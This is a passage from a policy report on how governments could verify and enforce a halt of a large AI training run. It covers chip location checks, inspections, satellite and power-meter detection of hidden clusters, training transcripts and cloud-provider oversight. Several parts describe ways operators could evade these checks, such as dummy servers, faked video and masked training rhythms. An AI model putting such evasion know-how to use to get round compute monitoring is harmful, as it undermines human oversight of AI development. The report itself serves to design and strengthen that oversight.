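The ordinary method, with keys, is closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration on H100s and quotes Grunewald explaining that modern GPUs can already prove their identity cryptographically. The method still needs mainly a software update for the chips and a network of landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the update would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The upper estimate for the servers is about 63 cents a year for each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

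In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a read-only program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The software supports Nvidia's three latest generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the two newer ones it also offers attestation, meaning that the chip signs a statement about its own identity and state.

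On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds, which specialise in renting out accelerators, would use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips during audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not given a start date, explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit, or disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

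The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s, they could carry out the month-long example run. But they make up at most a few per cent of the world's AI computing power, even if they are all the newest kind. The new requirement does not apply to sites in the United States, such as Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, or to Google's TPUs. Nvidia also collects the evidence itself and has a commercial interest in its customers. A government that planned to rely on the results during a halt would do better to run some landmark servers itself.

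### Inspectors, cameras and couriers

Officials can also inspect chips in person. CSET found timing more cost-effective than inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would similarly use timing as a continuous first check, add video for periodic confirmation, and send people when something looked wrong or an export was especially risky.

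For an on-site inspection, the company hands over its inventory, a plan of the cabinets, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspectors then count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records and photograph what they find. Even without a reliable inventory, inspectors can notice that a building is too small to hold the chips a company claims to keep there.

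Inspectors should also test the equipment. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that non-working dummies stood in for smuggled servers. An inspector who chose a few at random and had them switched on would probably have uncovered the scheme. The best confirmation would be to have a switched-on chip sign a challenge with its key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines operate, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with the list submitted in advance, to catch impostors.

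As with spot checks of a registry, a small sample is enough. If dummies have replaced a tenth of the servers, testing 29 servers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Most of the expense comes from getting trained people to the site and past its security, which is hard for an agency as short of staff as BIS.

Video inspection costs less than a visit and can be done in two ways. In the first, the company installs fixed cameras with built-in certificates showing that the footage comes from those devices. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone tampering with one would be filmed. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular cabinet or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as less effective than a visit, mainly because AI can now generate convincing live video,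 although unpredictable requests make the video harder to fake. Video also cannot confirm that a chip works unless the auditor combines it with a signed reply.

A random return request brings the chips to the inspectors. BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips, by an established courier, to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already remove faulty chips regularly. BIS could also lend replacements from a reserve. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a replica.

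Return requests also work on chips that are switched off, so they are useful after a power cut. But their precision depends on how far a courier can travel before the deadline. If a chip reaches an office in Kuala Lumpur within a day, it was almost certainly not in a secret cluster in China, but one that reaches Washington within two days could have come from almost any American data centre. Inside one country, the request mainly shows that the owner still has the chip.

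| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald for export controls | Can it check chips that are switched off? | How well does it locate them? | Main weakness in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of signed replies | High | No | To the region, or more closely with a landmark server nearby | Falls silent when the power is cut |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes, but testing them requires power | To the cabinet | Takes staff and access to the building |
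| Fixed cameras | Medium | Yes | To the room, if the footage is genuine | Somebody must install them beforehand |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Yes | To the cabinet, if the footage is genuine | Needs cooperative staff on the site |
| Random return request | High | Yes | To the area within courier range | Says little about which domestic site a chip is in |

An operator who is defying an order will probably refuse both an inspector and a video call. Officials would then need a search warrant, which would at least lead them to the people who can switch the machines off.

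All these methods start from a list of declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities in Iraq and missed the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors who checked every registered data centre perfectly could similarly miss a hidden cluster.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States may soon require some form of location checking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covered advanced AI chips in two export-control categories and would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법,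 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provision of the committee's text. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. As far as practicable, and with techniques feasible at the time, the mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

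The text is looser than the duty to track chips that news reports often describe. The mechanism may be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would qualify. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require, so it could require only inspections and never require a chip to reply to a landmark server. ZDNet Korea adds that companies' existing security practices could count and that the Secretary could waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

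The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century. If it becomes law in December, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

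Even then, the duty would apply to chips abroad, so it would give officials no new information about a cluster whose chips had never left the United States, where a halt order to an American developer would most likely apply. A domestic registry with location checks would need a separate law.

### The arguments over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's own representatives told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by his account, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster admits that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond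 to requests for comment. His account matters less since 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would itself require foreign customers to use location software, which makes it hard to maintain that the technique is infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because nobody has published results showing how well the software works against an owner who is determined to cheat.

The industry also fears losing sales. In Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, executives predict that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would help Chinese competitors. A foreign buyer may prefer a chip that does not report to an American company. Schneier (2025) notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged location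 tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The regulator cited a claim by unnamed American experts, but even unproven suspicion can reduce sales.

Supporters reply that verification could make trade easier. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that honest owners could use it to prove that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer, which might reduce their paperwork. IAPS hopes that it would lessen the need for export bans on whole countries. Both benefits depend on governments relaxing other controls in return, and the provisions described above do not commit them to doing so.

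IAPS says that the method lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without giving anyone a way to monitor them unilaterally. This is reassuring if the method only times signed replies, which need not reveal anything about the work a chip is doing, but less so if the software also sends performance data to the manufacturer. If the law required owners to reply, refusing could also be treated as evidence of smuggling.

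Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues instead that the bill is too weak. A "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is much too long, given how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The Commerce Department could address both criticisms without a change in the law by inspecting at short notice and acting before the deadline.

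### Locating chips without being able to stop them

Nvidia has long said that its chips should contain no kill switches, which are functions that let somebody disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill of the same name, replies that the bill forbids them. However, the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause prevents the government from using this Act to demand such functions, but as quoted it would not stop a chipmaker from adding them voluntarily or another law from requiring them.

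The Act would therefore help officials locate chips but would not give them a way to stop them. If a check showed that a declared cluster in Malaysia had moved, the chips would keep running while officials looked for the new site and for someone there who could switch them off. This matters least when the operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, officials would have to use the slower methods available for any other data centre, such as a court order or a power cut.

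Foster wants to go further, and Infobae reports that he plans a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting. A government could then refuse licences to the chips in a particular run without the operator's help. If chips had to renew their licences only once a month, a 10^26 FLOP run on Colossus 2, which would take about two days, could finish before the refusal had any effect. Daily renewal would be fast enough, but a fault or an attack on the licensing system could then shut down every licensed chip in the country within a day. Unless each licence were tied to a particular job, refusing it would also stop other customers' work on the same chips.

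## How can an undeclared cluster be found, and training on it detected?

A developer can leave a cluster off a register but must still house, cool and power the chips. At the largest sites, all of this is visible from space. A small site may show nothing unusual, and officials would then depend on purchase records or an insider's report.

Once inspectors find a cluster, they must still determine whether it is being used to train the forbidden model, train a permitted one, or answer customers' questions. That nearly always requires access to the site.

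### Satellite images

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is the best public example of this kind of search. Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling is especially useful because the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

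Epoch's researchers, for example, had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

The images also help to estimate a site's size. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how the number and size of the fans relate to the heat that a unit can remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gave an estimate of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, three gallons a minute make one "ton" of cooling, which is 4,396 watts:

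144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures agree almost exactly. In other cases, Epoch's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Images seldom show who is using the machines. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks that identification as speculative.

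On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30–79%. This estimate is a poor measure of how well satellites would reveal a secret cluster, because Epoch usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or another database. Epoch also says that it can miss sites below 100 MW, and that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of accelerators but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

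Searching without a tip is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before each detection method fails. It draws on Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer when supporting equipment is included.

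Cooling is again the reason. Large cooling towers are economic only above 5–10 MW. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

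Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a deliberately concealed site could escape notice even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Heat, power lines and electricity records

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large cluster usually shows up in thermal images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, adds that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a very large data centre. It says that probably no large data centre today gets its power through buried lines. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating,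 but heat does not reveal what the machines are computing.

Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand is high and almost constant. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre runs around the clock. So do chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW each, enough for about 54,000 H100s, so officials following up large, constant loads would visit many mines. The draft treaty allows for this sort of burden and includes a suggestion that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

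A site that generates all its own power does not appear in the electricity company's records. But gas turbines and backup generators normally require an air-quality permit, and Epoch finds that applications often give the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Permits can overstate what gets built, because companies delay, shrink or abandon projects. Many governments also do not publish permits.

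The table shows how the signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's allowance of 1 kilowatt per H100, and the times use the same efficiency as the example run of 10^26 FLOP.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | What satellites can reveal if nobody hides the site | What resembles it in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | Almost certainly a data centre | Smelters, the larger cryptocurrency mines |
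| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | Usually a data centre | Factories, hospital and university campuses, several hundred or more other data centres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | A building with ordinary chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Nothing distinctive | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

The limits of satellites are less serious for a run at a single site, because a site too small for a satellite to recognise would need most of a year or longer to complete even the example run. This reasoning does not hold if somebody links many small sites together. Satellites also could not help to enforce the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

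Other outside methods work better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. For example, sensors near a suspected underground site might pick up vibrations from its cooling equipment, but someone must first know where to put them.

### Purchase records and insiders

Officials can also look for undeclared clusters by tracing chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Sales records alone therefore do not rule out a dangerous hidden cluster, but a site housing a million chips would be hard to miss in satellite images. Using both methods pushes a secret developer towards smaller clusters and slower runs.

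A purchase record may lead to a warehouse, a reseller or a company's registered office, so investigators can more often use it to identify someone to question than to find a building to inspect.

An employee can report a site of any size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple and among the measures governments could use soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large cluster needs builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers, while a small one may need only a few trusted people. An informant can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a technician who has seen racks of accelerators may not know what is being trained on them.

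The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer such people money. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of enactment. Anyone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and employers could not fire or harass whoever made it.

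Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version of the bill in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). The Senate had passed the bill and sent it to the House by late May 2026, but the House does not appear to have passed it since.

The bill rewards reports of export violations, so it might expose a cluster of smuggled chips abroad. It would not reward an engineer who reported that a halted run had resumed in Texas on legally bought chips. Existing reward schemes have similar gaps. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which cover matters such as tariff evasion and fraud in government contracts.

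Congress could offer the same kind of reward for reporting violations of a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine is $20 million a day, so a company that defied a halt for ten days could be fined $200 million. A reward of 10–30% of that would be $20–60 million, which few employees would ignore. But a shell company with no assets couldn't pay the fine, so the government would have to guarantee a minimum reward from its own funds.

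### Why training makes power use pulse

Once officials have access to a site, they can look for signs of training. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results before any of them starts the next step. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls roughly once a second.

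*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which power falls by about 30% during each exchange. In the 140 MW example run, power would swing by up to 42 MW every second. Serving customers produces no such regular swing, because requests arrive at random and the system constantly adds new ones to the work in progress.

The beat drifts because one slow chip delays all the others, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. Their program cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It reports training if it finds a strong enough frequency that persists from piece to piece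 and changes only gradually.

The program was tested on simulated data centres. In each, one large job used 90% of the computers' peak power and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. The program had to judge whether the large job was training or inference. When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference cases. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the training runs, but this fell to 23% when the beat drifted moderately.

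The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter would not work because it records the total over many minutes. The verifier would need to fit a suitable meter where the power enters the site, but would not have to trust the operator or touch the chips.

An operator who tries to conceal training can lower the detection rate, but in the simulations the method still detected most concealed runs within a day, and concealment made training more expensive. All these results come from computer-generated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real cluster, and they had to devise their own model of how inference appears in power readings, so the false-alarm rate at a real site could be quite different.

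A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% false-alarm rate per period, a site with no large training run would cause almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number by combining the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms. If it worked equally well at all 99 sites in Epoch's database, there would be about one false alarm a week.

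Ordinary activity can also produce a regular rhythm. Evaluating a model on a large set of questions repeats similar steps, as do some scientific programs, and on one tested chip the power-management system produced a rhythm of its own. A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that power use alone can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and wrote in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported some for simulated sites.

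The study did not test reinforcement learning. The cluster that adjusts the parameters should still pulse, but the separate machines that generate the attempts probably would not.

### Checking the work itself

A training transcript gives much stronger evidence than a power meter. Shavit, who proposed the idea in 2023, wanted developers to keep a record detailed enough for somebody else to repeat any part of the run. A check could work like this:

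1. The developer records its code, settings, training data and random-number seeds, and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It files a hash of each, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The verifier picks an interval at random.
3. Starting from the checkpoint at the beginning of the interval, the verifier repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. The result should match the next checkpoint. If it does not, the developer has to explain why.

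If the developer of the 29-day example run saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, the run would have about 4,200 intervals between checkpoints. As with dummy servers, checking 29 at random would very probably catch a developer that had falsified a tenth of them. On a verifier's cluster of 1,000 H100s, a hundredth the size of the original, checking each interval would take about 17 hours, and checking all 29 would take about 20 days. That is fast enough for an audit but much too slow for an emergency.

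To repeat the work, the verifier needs the developer's code, data and parameters, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Rounding differences can also make an honest repetition differ slightly from the original, so the verifier must decide how close a match has to be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists recognising code and data designed to fool such a test as another unsolved problem.

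A transcript proves that a declared run happened as described. An undeclared cluster has no declared run, so transcripts become useful only after officials have found the site and ordered its controller to account for its work. If the controller cannot produce a transcript for a month of heavy use, officials have good reason to investigate further.

Network monitoring means observing the data that chips send each other. It also requires access, because the training results they exchange stay on the cluster's internal network. Someone watching the site's internet connection would see little more than occasional downloads and uploads, so the verifier would attach devices called network taps to the cables between the servers.

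*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check what a computing cluster has run without giving the verifier a copy of everything. The operator keeps the evidence but commits to its contents in advance. The verifier can later demand that a random part of it be sent to a secure computer that both sides have reason to trust. This computer repeats the work and releases only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

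The network could also restrict what the machines can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything outside. Answers to customers are short pieces of text and would pass easily. Training updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would not. Over a link of one gigabit per second, a single exchange would take:

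2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

Ordinary synchronous training makes such an exchange about once a second. The limit is less effective against training methods that exchange updates only occasionally.

Small companies are starting to build such tools. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (Free Times, 2026) describes two approaches. Lucid Computing is developing software that would run in a protected part of the chip and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design repeats parts of a data centre's work to check that the centre is running an approved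 model. Both approaches depend on the operator's cooperation, and neither can detect training in a hidden data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for an independent team of testers that would publish failures as well as successes. Until such results exist, a government should not rely on these tools against an operator with a strong reason to cheat.

| Method | Access the verifier needs | What it could show | Main gap |
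|---|---|---|---|
| Fast power meter | The power supply of the site or hall | That synchronous training is probably under way | Does not identify the model |
| Network taps | The cables between servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs more development and testing |
| Training transcript | Code, data, checkpoints and a trusted cluster | That a declared run happened as described | Omits work that nobody declared |
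| Software on the chip | Suitable chips and the operator's cooperation | Whether the chip is training or running a given model | Relies on the chip's own security |
| Interviews | The staff | Any of these | Staff may lie or not know |

### Is it the run named in the order?

Suppose a power meter shows that a newly discovered cluster is training something, and whoever controls the cluster says it is a weather model. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which run a rhythm in the power draw belongs to or how large that run is, so an official enforcing an order against one particular run would need more evidence.

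Energy use roughly indicates how much training a cluster could have done. The example run uses 140 MW for 29 days, or about 97 gigawatt-hours. If a cluster with similar chips has used only 10 gigawatt-hours since the order, it has probably completed no more than about a tenth of such a run. Newer chips do more work with the same energy, so the official must know which type is in use. Kimpson and colleagues consider energy a weak limit on an operator who is trying to cheat.

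The frequency of the rhythm depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the arrangement of the hardware, so it might help show that a halted run has resumed. If a meter recorded the run before the halt, a similar rhythm on the same machines afterwards would be suspicious, but many different runs could share a frequency near one beat a second.

The best evidence is in the model's parameters. If officials have preserved a checkpoint from the halted run, they can compare its parameters directly with those of the model on the suspect cluster. A model recently resumed from the checkpoint will still closely resemble it, while an independently trained model will not. Comparing hashes is of limited use because a hash identifies only an exact copy, and a single step of further training would change it completely. A secure computer could compare the parameters and report only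 how similar the two models are, which would protect an innocent company's secrets.

Job logs, code, training data and the accounts that started the work can supply the rest. Officials would also need them if somebody had started again from scratch with the same method. The new run would have different parameters, so an order that names only a checkpoint and its descendants would not cover it. Officials should therefore also describe the data, the code and the intended model in the order.

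### Confirming that the run has stopped

If the run had a site to itself, the simplest way to confirm that it has stopped is to switch off every chip there. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from one point. The meter should then show only lighting, security systems and other small loads. If the site still drew 1% of the example run's 140 MW, that power could supply at most 1,000 H100s, which would need eight years to complete a new run of the same size.

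The power has to stay off, so officials could seal the circuit breakers and cabinets, point cameras at them, and visit occasionally to check the seals. Ansari argues that such monitoring equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard in nuclear inspections. If a seal is broken, officials would know to inspect the site, and restarting a large training run takes long enough to make a prompt visit worthwhile.

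Disconnecting the network between cabinets is a milder alternative. The machines keep their power, so they can still answer location checks and perhaps serve customers, but they cannot work together on a large model. A single cabinet of 72 accelerators would take decades to perform 10^26 FLOP. Officials would have to inspect the cables, because staff could reconnect them much more easily than they could hide a 140 MW power draw.

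Controlling access to the checkpoints is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a closely monitored data centre. For a halt, the developer would first have to list everywhere it stores checkpoints, including remote backups. It could then encrypt them and split the key so that neither the developer nor the government could decrypt them alone. Investigators could still examine the model if both sides agreed, and the developer could resume training if a court overturned the order. Deleting the checkpoints would make both impossible, and a hidden copy might survive anyway.

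A 14-terabyte checkpoint can be sent over a fast link in about 19 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second when the order arrived, the same transfer would take 13 days, and sending the parameters alone would take about 44 hours. The limit would give officials time to secure the storage, but it would not affect copies sent earlier.

### When other customers share the site

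The example run would draw roughly 85 MW at Colossus 2 if its share of the site's power matched its 7% share of the computing. An outsider's estimate of the site's total consumption could easily be off by more than that, since the typical range for large sites would span about 250 MW there. An official who did not know the site's normal load therefore could not tell from the total that the run had ended. The owner might also give the machines to another customer within minutes, so the total would hardly change.

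The rhythm would be just as ambiguous, because a real shared site may have several companies training large models at once, whereas the simulated sites had one dominant job. Ending one run would remove its rhythm but leave the others.

Officials would therefore need separate meters on the halls or cabinets that the halted run used, and someone would have to tell them which ones those were. They could then seal only those machines. At $1.44 per chip per hour, the price at which the example run costs $100 million, the owner of 100,000 idle chips would lose about $3.5 million in rent a day, and may have had nothing to do with the violation. If the chips belong to a cloud service that constantly moves customers between machines, there may be no fixed set of cabinets to seal.

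The government could instead let the owner rent the machines to someone else, and then check what the new customer runs on them. But if that customer is lawfully training a model, the power meter will detect the training, and an inspector will have to look at the customer's job logs or parameters to confirm that it is not the halted run.

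## What changes when the run uses rented cloud computers?

If a developer renting cloud computers refuses an order to halt, or if outsiders don't know who the developer is, officials have to go through the cloud provider. The provider can shut the machines down but may know little about what they are computing. If the developer cooperates, the order works the same way whether it rents or owns its chips.

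### How developers rent a cluster

Cloud customers can rent whatever machines are available on demand, paying by the second or hour, or reserve machines for days or months. A large training run almost always needs a reservation, because a provider seldom has tens of thousands of idle chips on one fast network.

For a large deal, the provider may buy the hardware specifically for one customer. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth roughly $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer.

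Other companies may stand between the chips' owner and their user. A reseller can rent 20,000 chips and sublet them to five customers, and one of those customers may be a subsidiary renting for its parent. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US agencies are investigating over possible export violations, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

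A register of owners and addresses would list only the operator, as with the chips that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand. INF Tech would appear only if the register also listed tenants, and a reseller's customers would appear only if the reseller had to list them. Tenants change much more often than buildings, so their entries would soon be out of date.

The customer may also know little about the machines. It logs in over a network and sees a chip model and a region. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that a provider or reseller could substitute a different chip, move the job or misstate the site. They wrote a program that an ordinary tenant can use to check. With 168 measuring points around the world, they placed a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its stated data centre. With only 30 points for another chip, they could narrow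 its location only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. A developer that has to list its sites for a halt may therefore unknowingly repeat a false address from its provider.

### The four roles of a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* argued in 2024 that cloud providers could help enforce AI rules, roughly as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. The paper gives providers four roles, and the third column below applies each role to a halt.

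| Role | What the provider does | Use in a halt | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, networks, model parameters and data | Makes it harder to copy a checkpoint out | Good against opportunists, inadequate against expert state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of who rented what, and when | Shows which account uses which machines | High |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and whether its work matches what it declared | Helps to identify the run and confirm that it stopped | Likely for identity and large jobs; not possible for details of code or data |
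| Enforcer | Slows, limits or cuts off access | Stops the machines | High for a whole account; not possible for one model without seeing code or data |

The main difficulty, shown in the last row, is that a provider can already cut off a customer but may be unable to tell which of that customer's jobs the order covers.

### Estimating a job's type and size

Cloud providers collect a lot of data to bill customers and keep their machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts this data by how much it reveals of the customer's confidential information.

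| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, payment cards and login addresses | Yes | Who pays and who logs in | Often |
| Billing records, such as the type and number of chips and the hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly |
| Cluster measurements, such as power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines are working together | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
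| Machine measurements, such as how busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Whether the job looks like training, and how much arithmetic it involves | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer is running | The provider cannot normally look |

Billing records alone rule out nearly every cloud customer. Suppose an account has rented 100,000 H100s on one fast network for 60 days. At the efficiency of the example run, it could have performed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A customer with 500 chips could not have come close. But the first customer's bill would look the same if it had run fifty small experiments instead of one large training run.

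Workload classification can help separate these cases. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips stay about equally busy, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A provider would list the few hardware arrangements it offers that are big enough for such a run, then collect examples of known jobs on each and use them to set limits or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they were running, and the provider would follow up if the measurements did not match the declaration. As with power meters, reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise than pre-training.

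Classifiers that identify AI jobs have done well in early tests, but under easy conditions. Researchers trained classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computing centre, and these distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. At that rate, a provider with 200 large jobs would misjudge about ten. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

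### What encryption hides

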